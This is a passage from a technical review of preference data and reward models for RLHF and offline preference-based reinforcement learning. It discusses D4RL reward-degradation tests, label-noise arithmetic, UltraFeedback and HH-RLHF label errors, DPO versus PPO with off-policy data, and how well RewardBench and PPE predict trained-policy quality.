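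Lambert says training on AI feedback is now a standard method. He advises newcomers to try it first and expects larger operations to add human data later. Companies often regard their human data as a major technical advantage, but they publish little about how they use it, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it is one. In some published work, people label the hardest examples and a model labels the rest. NVIDIA has described training that mixes human preferences with feedback from language models. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a newer approach by Xia and colleagues, which combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and has guarantees for recovering human preferences.

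Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. AlpacaFarm's consistency figures support the claim about noise. The claim about bias is partly true by definition, because AlpacaFarm measured bias as disagreement with the human majority, which makes human bias zero. The distinction still matters for anyone buying labels, because averaging over more labels reduces noise but not bias.

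Language models can also score individual answers against a rubric instead of choosing between two answers. One model writes a rubric for each prompt, a list of criteria such as "names exactly five artifacts", and another checks an answer against it. The resulting score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. Lambert reports meaningful gains from this in scientific reasoning and factual accuracy, where a program can't verify the answers to many questions. Other researchers can inspect and reuse the criteria because they are written down, but a model still decides whether an answer meets them.

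## Fixed preference datasets

When a laboratory publishes its preference labels, everyone can train on the same judgements. If two groups test different methods on these labels, neither has the advantage of better raters, and a third group can rerun both methods, paying only for computing time. But the dataset reflects one pool of raters, one set of instructions, and behaviour from the policies that existed at the time. Studies that share a dataset also share its errors. If the raters favoured long answers, studies that train on some of their labels and test on the rest will all reward length, and agreement between those studies is not evidence that other people like long answers.

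### Learning from recorded behaviour

In control research, a fixed dataset contains recordings of behaviour as well as labels. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy using only recorded behaviour. The most common source of recordings is D4RL, a 2020 collection that covers simulated robots, mazes and a few other tasks. Each dataset is named after its task and the skill of the recorded policy. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "expert" ones from a fully trained policy, and "medium-replay" ones from the many versions of a policy as it trained to medium skill.

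A preference study on D4RL usually takes these steps:

1. Raters or a simulated teacher compare pairs of recorded segments.
2. The researchers fit a reward model to the labels and use it to score every recorded step.
3. An offline algorithm trains a policy on the recordings with these scores in place of the true reward.
4. The policy acts in the simulator, and the researchers measure how much true reward it collects.

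A high return in the last step does not always indicate a good reward model. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this by training policies without the labels. They gave every recorded step the same reward, either zero or the dataset's average, and otherwise trained as usual. On many datasets, these policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward.

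They measured the loss with a degradation percentage:

degradation = max(T − best, 0) / (T − worst) × 100%

T is the return after training on the true reward. "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of three other returns: after training on the constant, after training on zeros, and from a policy that acts at random.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Degradation |
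|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

In Maze2D-umaze, a ball has to reach a fixed target in a small maze. The return is 104.4 with the true reward and 56.5 with the best uninformative reward, so the loss is 47.9. That is about 87% of the range, which is 104.4 − 49.5 = 54.9. In HalfCheetah-medium, a running task, the loss is 111.6 out of 4,381.8, or 2.5%. In Hopper-medium, where a one-legged robot hops forward, the constant reward did better than the true reward, so the loss counts as zero.

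Shin and colleagues kept a dataset for testing reward learning if its degradation was about 20% or more. Only 5 of the 17 datasets passed, including two from mazes and one from a traffic simulation. The behavior recorded in these datasets is either random or aimed at many different goals, so copying it does not solve the task.

Screening the datasets affects which conclusions a comparison can support. Shin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which pairs to label, with scores scaled so that 100 matches the true reward. Scores ranged from 61 to 94 on Maze2D-umaze, but only from 89 to 94 on Hopper-medium. Some rejected datasets also gave wide ranges. On HalfCheetah-expert, one method scored 176 and another 86, although the constant reward had already matched the true one there. That gap is probably noise, since each score averages only three runs, but a researcher who had not screened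 the datasets might have used it to declare one method better.

However, a low degradation percentage can also occur because training fails under every reward, so the choice of reward makes no difference. With the true reward, the offline algorithm scored 4,096 on the medium HalfCheetah recordings but only 468 on the expert ones, so it evidently failed to learn from the expert recordings. The percentages for the kitchen tasks are also unreliable. For one of these tasks, the published returns are 0.3 with the true reward and 0.5 with the constant reward, which should give 0% degradation, but the table lists 16.7%.

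### Why a wrong reward can work

Shin and colleagues point out that offline algorithms often behave like imitation learning, and prove that the algorithm in their main table reduces to copying the recordings when every reward is zero. This explains why good recordings produce good policies, but not why some policies trained on wrong rewards do better than the recordings.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that offline training gives a policy what they call a survival instinct. An offline algorithm has no data on situations outside its recordings, so its designers make it pessimistic, meaning that it treats unfamiliar actions as leading to bad results. The policy therefore learns to stay in situations that the recordings cover for as long as it can.

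They illustrate this with a small grid that contains a key (reward +1) and lava (reward −1). Recordings that touch the lava end there, recordings that wander run until the time limit, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. An algorithm that assumes the worst whenever a recording ends will head for the key, because that is the only place where the recordings never end. It does so whether the rewards it was given are all zero, random, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. An agent that copies the recordings fails because many of them end badly.

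In mathematical terms, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

maximise the given reward, subject to never leaving the recorded situations and actions

The reward hardly matters if every policy that meets the constraint is good, but if some are bad, the algorithm needs the reward to select the good ones.

Hopper fits the first description. Its episodes end when the robot falls, so longer recordings are better, and in Hopper-medium the return is almost proportional to the length. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end early, and all its recordings last 1,000 steps. Training on wrong rewards in HalfCheetah mostly produced policies no better than the recordings. HalfCheetah-medium appears solved in the zero-reward test because the algorithm improved little on the recordings even with the true reward. The two low percentages in the table above therefore have different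 explanations.

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms to test how general the effect is. It appeared in dozens of datasets, including robot-arm tasks, where a recording ends in success or runs out of time. It was weakest for varied recordings such as the medium-replay sets, which offer many ways to survive. Variety makes a policy more dependent on its reward, so the usual aim of collecting recordings that are as varied as possible can do harm when the reward is poor.

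The effect also depends on the algorithm. Two provably pessimistic algorithms performed best with wrong rewards, while the popular algorithm CQL failed almost completely with them on every dataset for Walker2d, a two-legged walking task. A dataset may need a reward with one algorithm but not another, so researchers have to repeat the test for the algorithm they use.

Li and colleagues recommend doing this as a routine part of evaluation, and suggest a score for how much a dataset helps:

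estimated bias = J* / max(J* − J_wrong, 0)

J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and J_wrong is the lowest return among the policies trained on the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100 and J_wrong is 80, the score is 100/(100 − 80) = 5. If J_wrong equals J*, the score is infinite, as it was for the expert recordings of Hopper and Walker2d.

### Datasets built to need a reward

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made new recordings because of these findings. Their main set covers eight robot-arm tasks and mixes behaviour from all stages of a policy's training. They then reran existing methods on it with 500 labels from a simulated teacher. These are the success rates, averaged over the eight tasks:

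| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| True reward | 86% |
| LiRE, the new method | 75% |
| SeqRank (compares each new segment with the previous one) | 50% |
| OPRL (Shin and colleagues' method) | 43% |
| Preference Transformer | 41% |
| Plain reward model | 40% |
| IPL (no separate reward model) | 24% |
| DPPO (no separate reward model) | 15% |

Several methods that had reported gains on D4RL did no better here than a plain reward model. DPPO came last, although the paper that introduced it, *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), reports a higher average for it than for Preference Transformer. These methods probably have real weaknesses that did not show up on D4RL, though the tasks also differ in other ways, and every method may need retuning for new recordings.

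LiRE sorts segments into ranked lists. The rater compares each new segment with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on until the new segment has a position. If C beats B and B beats A, the list also implies that C beats A, so each answer from the rater yields about 11 training pairs.

LiRE's lead in the table has a second source. Choi and colleagues also replaced the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula, so that

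P(A preferred to B) = R(A) / [R(A) + R(B)]

where R is the summed reward, kept positive. On four of the tasks, this change alone raised the plain reward model's average success rate from 30% to 49%, and the lists raised it further to 73%. SeqRank rises from 50% to 62% over all eight tasks with the same formula. The ranked lists do help, but nearly half of the improvement over the plain model on those four tasks came from a formula that any of the rival methods could have adopted.

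D4RL remains in use. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested a faster way to choose informative pairs on 12 of its datasets, with 60 simulated labels for each. Policies trained on the different methods' reward models earned similar returns, equal to or slightly below those from the true reward. This is weak evidence that the reward models are equally good, because returns would also be similar if many of the datasets barely need a reward. Their main measure, how well each reward model predicts held-out labels, does not have this problem. By that measure, their method matched or beat the alternatives with simulated labels, but no method predicted crowdworkers' labels well, which they attributed to differences between the raters.

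Recorded behaviour can also make it unclear what the raters were rewarding. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks to show this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In one group of tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. In most successful recordings, the agent walks to the goal and stops, so still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward still water instead. In another task, the correct door is nearly always in the upper wall during training but can be in any wall during testing.

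Chen and colleagues trained reward models on the recordings, then let new policies act freely and collect the learned reward. In a task with lava, the standard method averaged a return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some reward models learned the right goal and others the wrong one. A method that picks the most informative recordings and ranks them averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Five runs is a small sample, and Chen and colleagues describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

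The faults in the rewards became visible in these tasks because the agent could act freely. A pessimistic offline algorithm would have kept the agent close to the recordings, in which still water and the goal appear together, and might never have revealed the fault.

### Human labels for the same recordings

With fixed recordings, researchers can have people and a simulated teacher label the same segments. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *Preference Transformer* for mazes, walking robots and robot arms. They did the human labeling themselves, watching pairs of three-second clips and giving 100 to 1,000 labels per dataset. This took ten minutes for most datasets and one to two hours for the largest jobs.

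The human raters' labels disagreed with the simulated teacher's at rates that Kim and colleagues call "quite high" on all tasks. In one of their examples, a four-legged robot lies on its back near the goal in the first clip and walks upright farther away in the second. The simulated teacher prefers the first clip because the robot is closer, while the human rater prefers the second because a robot on its back will not get any farther. The written instructions told raters to mark down robots that had fallen or were heading the wrong way, so the disagreement reflects a systematic difference between the raters' criteria and the simulated teacher's.

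The ranking of methods also depended on whether the labels were simulated or human. The researchers compared a plain reward model, which scores each step separately, with two that take earlier steps into account: an LSTM, an older type of network, and their own Preference Transformer, which also learns how much weight to give each moment. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On four walking and hopping datasets with simulated labels, the LSTM scored 86 and the other two each scored 80. With human labels, Preference Transformer scored 84, the LSTM 71 and the plain model 62.

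*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* gives a similar reason for caution. Preference Transformer combined with the CQL algorithm did much worse with simulated labels than with human ones, while the results of other methods changed little.

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected human labels on a larger scale. They paid about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics to label recordings from 30 tasks, and published the labels for others to reuse. Workers read a task description and saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. Experts also labelled some of the pairs, and the researchers discarded work that fell below a set accuracy on those pairs.

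To test these precautions, they labelled 300 segments of a left-turn driving task themselves. Workers' agreement with those labels rose when they saw the examples, and rose again to 98% when the filter was on. This is only one task, and some of the rise is expected because the filter removes work that disagrees with the experts. The filter catches carelessness but also makes the stored labels reflect the researchers' idea of the task more than the workers'.

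These are the average scores on nine walking, hopping and running datasets, for three offline algorithms:

| Algorithm | Reward model | Simulated labels | Crowd labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Plain | 73.7 | 73.3 | 81.6 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 | 81.6 |
| CQL | Plain | 50.9 | 50.1 | 78.3 |
| CQL | Transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 | 78.3 |
| TD3BC | Plain | 74.8 | 51.9 | 76.5 |
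| TD3BC | Transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 | 76.5 |

With IQL and CQL, the label source makes little difference, and the same reward model does better with either source. With TD3BC, the plain model is ahead by 11 points with simulated labels, but the transformer is ahead by 20 with crowd labels, so choosing a reward model using simulated labels would have led to the wrong choice for this crowd. Both gaps are several times larger than variation between runs would be expected to produce, though three runs per dataset give only a rough measure of that variation.

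Crowd labels did at least as well as simulated ones in all five Atari games that Yuan and colleagues tried, but the difference was tiny in three of them. It was clearest in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Qbert (11,302 against 8,171). In tasks like left-turn driving, the "true" reward is only an attempt to write down what people want. Here it was an eight-part formula that the researchers had revised several times. The policy trained on this formula succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 70% for the policy trained on crowd labels. In one illustrated case, the formula-trained policy hit the car in front, while the one trained on crowd labels stopped and waited.

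Yuan and colleagues built their transformer from Kim and colleagues' code, and the two studies share eight datasets and one offline algorithm, IQL. Yuan and colleagues' results can therefore serve as a replication of the earlier study with new raters. Each row of the table shows averages over four datasets for policies trained on human labels.

| Datasets | Reward model | Kim and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
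|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping and walking | Plain | 62.4 | 89.5 |
| | Transformer | 83.7 | 74.9 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Plain | 20.2 | 51.7 |
| | Transformer | 49.4 | 51.1 |

The transformer's advantage did not replicate. On Hopper-medium-replay, the plain model scored 12 and the transformer 85 in the first study, but they scored 87 and 23 in the second. The labels came from researchers in one study and a filtered crowd in the other, and the code also differed. In the second study, the plain model averages three networks and limits the size of each reward, which may be why it did so much better in the mazes. These results don't show whether the labels or the code caused the reversal. Running each study's code on the other's stored labels would show which did, without new raters.

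Hopper-medium-replay is also one of the datasets on which Shin and colleagues found that using a constant reward did not reduce performance. If a policy trained on a learned reward scores 12 there, that reward may well be worse than no reward information, at least with IQL.

### Language datasets and their errors

Stored answers play the part of recordings in language datasets. Three well-known examples differ in who compared them.

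Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF dataset in 2022. Crowdworkers chatted with the company's models and chose between two answers at each turn. In one part of the dataset, they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the dataset records as the rejected one. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

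In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined how well a reward model can learn these labels. They ran two versions of an open reward model, one trained on HH-RLHF and one not, on the dataset's 160,800 pairs. The version not trained on HH-RLHF agreed with the human choice on 57% of the pairs, and the trained version agreed on 74%. The trained version therefore contradicted 26% of the labels it had seen in training. On 8% of the pairs, it disagreed with the human choice where the other version had agreed.

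Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo mark each answer for 19 features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence, and derived a preference from its marks. This preference matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. The researchers attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous entries, in which the chosen answer has bad features or the rejected answer has good ones.

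Some of these labels must be mistakes, since a worker can misread an answer or click the wrong button. But two models can also make the same mistake. After training, the reward model still scored eloquent answers 0.81 points higher than comparable plain ones, and it contradicted the human labels more often when answers were rewritten in a more positive tone. If GPT-4 Turbo has a similar bias toward polished answers, the two models will agree on the more polished answer even when the human rater correctly preferred the plainer one.

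Other disagreements have no right answer. A refusal is usually more harmless and less helpful than a direct reply, so a rater who can give only one label has to decide which matters more. Revel and colleagues needed a rule for this too, and put helpfulness first. Putting harmlessness first would have changed some of GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, and therefore which pairs look mislabelled.

A group at Fudan University has published a version of HH-RLHF that includes each pair's average score gap across ten reward models. Users can drop or reverse the labels that conflict most with the reward models' scores. This removes obvious mistakes, but also sound judgements where the reward models make the same error.

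UltraFeedback, released in 2023 by researchers at Tsinghua University and others, has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4, rather than human annotators, rated every answer on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique with an overall score. Users turn the scores into preference pairs, typically by taking the best answer as preferred and another as rejected.

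Staff at the data company Argilla noticed that a processing error had given some answers in UltraFeedback the highest possible overall score despite scathing critiques. Preference pairs built from that score trained models to prefer some of the worst answers. Argilla published a version that instead uses the average of the four separate ratings, and later removed prompts that overlapped with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The original team also corrected its scores. Several versions of UltraFeedback are therefore in circulation, and models in two papers that name it may have been trained on different labels.

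HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA published in 2025, again uses human raters. It has more than 40,000 comparisons covering general requests, science, programming and languages other than English. Raters say how much better one answer is and explain why, and the dataset keeps up to three individual ratings for each pair. These ratings and reasons let later users distinguish close calls from clear ones and differences in taste from rating mistakes, which they can't do with datasets that have a single label per pair, such as HH-RLHF.

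### How label errors affect a test

Researchers often test a reward model by measuring its agreement with held-out preference labels, and reward-model leaderboards do the same on a larger scale. If some of those labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model will score below 100%.

Suppose a fraction f of the labels are reversed at random, and a reward model picks the truly better answer with probability a. It agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong, so

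measured accuracy = (1 − f) × a + f × (1 − a) = f + (1 − 2f) × a

If a quarter of the labels are reversed, a reward model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of 0.25 + 0.5 × a. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, so the 10-point gap between them shrinks to 5. A perfect model would score 75%.

An error rate of about a quarter is realistic. Bai and colleagues reported that they agreed with their crowdworkers on 63% of pairs. Two groups of raters who each make random errors on 24.5% of pairs would agree at that rate, since 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63. Real disagreements about values would also lower agreement, so the true error rate could be smaller.

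A narrower gap also takes more pairs to detect. If the two models make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 26% of pairs, whether or not the labels contain errors. With perfect labels, the 10-point gap is twice its standard error at about 100 pairs. Reversing a quarter of the labels reduces the gap to 5 points, and it then takes about 410 pairs to reach the same threshold.

The formula also shows that a reward model's true accuracy can't be calculated from its agreement with the labels unless the label error rate is known. Revel and colleagues' reward model agreed with 74% of the labels. If 10% of the labels are reversed, its true accuracy is 80%. If 20% are reversed, it is 90%, and if 26% are, the model is perfect and every disagreement is due to a reversed label. Researchers therefore need an independent estimate of the error rate, for example from having several people label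 the same pairs.

Systematic labelling errors can give the worse reward model a higher score. Suppose again that a quarter of the labels are wrong, this time because raters chose a long answer over a better short one. Model X is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to length, so it still scores 70%. Model Y is right only 80% of the time, but it shares the raters' bias toward long answers, and all its mistakes fall on pairs that the raters also got wrong. It agrees with the label on those 20% of pairs and on the 75% that are labelled correctly, so it scores 95%, 25 points higher than Model X.

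Errors in the training labels have a less predictable effect, because a reward model can average out some random mistakes. When Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of their simulated labels, LiRE's performance dropped less than that of the plain reward model with the same formula. On a lever-pulling task, LiRE did better with 30% of labels reversed than the plain model did with none reversed. But these errors were random, so the result does not extend to biases that raters share.

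### Off-policy data

However accurate its labels are, a fixed dataset covers only the answers stored in it. Data is off-policy when the labelled answers come from a system other than the one being trained, so every fixed dataset becomes off-policy as soon as the policy starts to change. UltraFeedback is off-policy from the start for most users, since its answers come from 17 other models. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues labelled pairs of answers from the model they went on to train, so the pairs matched its behaviour at first.

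This matters when researchers compare training methods on one dataset, because DPO trains the policy on the stored answers, while PPO trains it on new answers that the policy generates.

Suppose raters preferred answer A to answer B, and the starting policy writes each of them 1% of the time and something else 98% of the time. DPO predicts the label from how far the policy has moved towards A and away from B:

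P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]))

To predict that 73% of raters prefer A, with β at 0.1, the bracket has to equal 10. The policy must therefore become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to write A as B. Very different policies meet this condition:

| Policy | A | B | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| A becomes common | 90% | 0.004% | 10% |
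| B disappears | 1% | 0.00005% | 99% |
| Both become rarer | 0.1% | 0.000005% | 99.9% |

The last three policies fit the label equally well. The first of them nearly always writes the preferred answer. The other two write neither A nor B in at least 99% of cases, and the label doesn't directly affect what they write instead. Which policy training produces depends on the network and on how what it learns from A and B generalizes to other answers.

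With PPO, the reward model scores those other answers, so training can improve them. But nobody has labelled them, so the reward model has to extrapolate from A and B. If it extrapolates well, PPO gains on answers that DPO learns little about, but otherwise PPO is prone to overoptimisation.

If the starting policy wrote the stored answers itself, the contrast is smaller. A and B are then typical of its own answers, so what it learns from DPO applies to the answers it tends to write, and the reward model is accurate where PPO begins. The ranking of DPO and PPO can therefore reverse between a dataset that the starting policy produced and one that it did not, even with the same methods and raters. Fine-tuning the policy on the preferred answers first also reduces the contrast, because it makes the stored answers more probable. A comparison of DPO with PPO is hard to interpret unless it reports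 which models wrote the answers and whether the policy was first fine-tuned on the preferred ones.

Labelling the policy's current answers would remove the mismatch, but the dataset would no longer be fixed, and the next group could not train on the same judgements. A cheaper precaution, which needs no raters, is to compute how probable the stored answers are under the starting policy before training. This shows whether the policy is likely to write the answers that were labelled.

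## Reward-model benchmarks and the policies they should predict

The easiest way to compare reward models is to have them score the same stored answers. A reward-model benchmark is a fixed list of prompts, each with at least one good answer and one or more worse ones. A model's accuracy is usually the share of prompts on which it scores the good answer highest. The test takes minutes and needs no raters, and anyone with the files can repeat it. But developers use reward models to train policies, so the benchmark is only useful if reward models that do better on it produce better policies.

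### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, appeared in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with two answers, and many of the prompts come from existing tests of language models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had typed into a chatbot. Except in the Ties subset, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

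| Part | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models find no factual errors in it |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written rubric requires |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly different one |
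| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any color of the rainbow |

In the Ties part, a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the correct ones. Otherwise, training would teach a policy to prefer one correct answer, such as "red", to another, such as "green", more strongly than it teaches the policy to avoid mistakes.

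Most of these answers can be judged right or wrong using facts or a written rule, so fewer labels depend on a rater's taste than in a preference dataset. As a result, the benchmark does not test which of two correct answers people would rather read.

Picking one answer out of four is harder than picking one out of two. If a reward model has an independent 90% chance of ranking the right answer above each wrong one, it puts the right answer first only 73% of the time (0.9³). Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The best model in the paper scored 84.1% overall and 66.3% on precise instruction following.

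The overall score is the unweighted average of the six parts' scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. The small parts also make the overall score less precise. For a reward model that scores about 73%, the standard error is roughly 1.2 points, so a one-point lead on the leaderboard is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Does the score predict the policy?

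Malik and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they used a supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B, a small open model, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven common tests, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They then selected the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average test result of the answers selected using it.

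The researchers picked a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got most questions right, which left the reward models few wrong answers to rule out. The correlation may therefore be lower for a developer with a strong policy. Most of the seven tests also have checkable answers, so the result is better evidence about correctness than about human preferences.

In the second test, they trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 reward models in turn, and measured the average result on nine skill tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. These are the ranges for each group of reward models:

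| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on data that matched the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but poor scorers | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on other data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

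For the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score made no visible difference to the PPO result. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. The three highest-scoring models, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were the best at choosing among 16 answers but barely improved the policy when used in PPO.

Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in later training, so even a small difference in lineage seems to matter. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues used a weaker KL penalty, but they do not establish its cause. They found that reward models slightly favor answers from their own model family, which might partly explain the gap. With only three Llama-based reward models and one starting policy, it is hard to know how general the effect is.

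A single correlation would hide all of this. The correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is 0.72 across the 17 runs but −0.72 without the three poor scorers, so its sign depends on whether the sample includes reward models that nobody would use. For best-of-16, the correlation stays positive without those three, at about 0.66.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports that, with larger reward models, a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat answers. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable.

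### Asking people about the trained policies

To build a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, directly measured whether people like a policy's answers, which the nine skill tests in the PPO experiment don't measure.

They started with nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. The top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the rejected one came from a randomly chosen rank. The researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena alongside three unmodified models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days.

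The nine policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, so the highest-rated policy would be expected to win 56% of votes against the lowest-rated. The original Llama was rated 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced policies rated slightly below that, though within the margin of error, so these well-regarded reward models brought no measurable benefit.

Next, the researchers looked for an inexpensive measurement that would have predicted these ratings. They computed 12 metrics on two sets of stored answers, one with 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes and one with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. The best predictor was the simplest metric, the share of individual votes that a reward model agreed with, which had a correlation of 0.77 with the rating of the policy trained with that model. Accuracy on checkable answers predicted the ratings less well.

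Another metric compared each reward model's ranking of the 20 language models that had written the stored answers with the ranking from human votes. Scores on this metric had almost no correlation with the policies' ratings. A reward model can rank 20 models correctly while misjudging many single answers, because the errors average out, but DPO learns from single pairs. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

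The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. It is also the highest of dozens of correlations, for different metrics and topics, so it would probably be lower for new reward models. The benchmark's votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so someone building a policy for other users has less reason to rely on the correlation.

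Frick and colleagues note that the result might not hold for PPO, and the later PPO experiment supports their caution. Malik and colleagues also scored their 17 reward models on PPE's human votes. The three built on Llama Instruct got 63.2% to 63.5%, matching or beating nearly all the others, but still produced poor policies. This may be because PPO, unlike the DPO runs, keeps using the reward model to score new answers.

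### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but PPO and similar methods also depend on how far apart those scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be a poor choice for training.

Suppose a policy answers a prompt in one of three ways. Reward models X and Y both score answers from 0 to 1, but X gives its highest and lowest scores to answers the policy almost never writes.

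| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 30% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

X ranks all three pairs correctly, while Y gets B and C the wrong way round. In the simplest kind of policy, one adjustable number controls how likely each answer is. Leaving out the KL penalty, training raises or lowers that number at a rate of

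probability × (score − average score)

The policy's average score is 0.498 from X and 0.26 from Y. The rate for answer A is therefore 0.2 × 0.022 = 0.0044 with X and 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.148 with Y, about 34 times as high. Y also wrongly pushes B down harder than C. Even so, the average true quality at first rises about 12 times as fast with Y as with X.

Best-of-4 sampling reverses the result. Both reward models pick A if it is among the four answers, which happens 59% of the time. If A is missing, X ranks B first and Y ranks C first. The average quality is therefore 0.79 with X and 0.62 with Y. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n. This may help explain why benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-16 results much better than PPO results.

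They call the spread of scores over a policy's own answers the reward variance. In the example it is 0.0002 for X and 0.14 for Y. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying X's scores by a large number may not fix this in practice, because developers estimate the rates from a few sampled answers, and the multiplication also magnifies the errors in those estimates. Preliminary experiments with rescaled scores showed the same pattern as before.

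The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated a gold reward model's scores as the truth. One reward model was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11, because it was made by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. The policy improved more slowly with it than with reward models that had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored answers from other models.

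These correlations cover six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy usually hurts. Variance mostly affects how fast a policy improves, and accuracy limits how much it can improve. The advantage of high variance fades in longer runs, where the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall with the less accurate reward models.

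Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. X's reward variance would be high for a policy that often wrote the answers at the two ends of X's scale. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another, so a single leaderboard ranking can't be right for every user.

The effect of a reward model's errors also depends on which answers it misscores. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that a wrong score does little damage if the policy hardly ever generates that answer. Errors usually do little damage on answers that score below the policy's average, too, since training makes those answers less likely anyway. An error can even help. If a mediocre answer is common and an excellent one is rare, correct scores may first draw the policy to the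 mediocre answer and keep it there for a long time. Scoring the mediocre answer too low prevents this.

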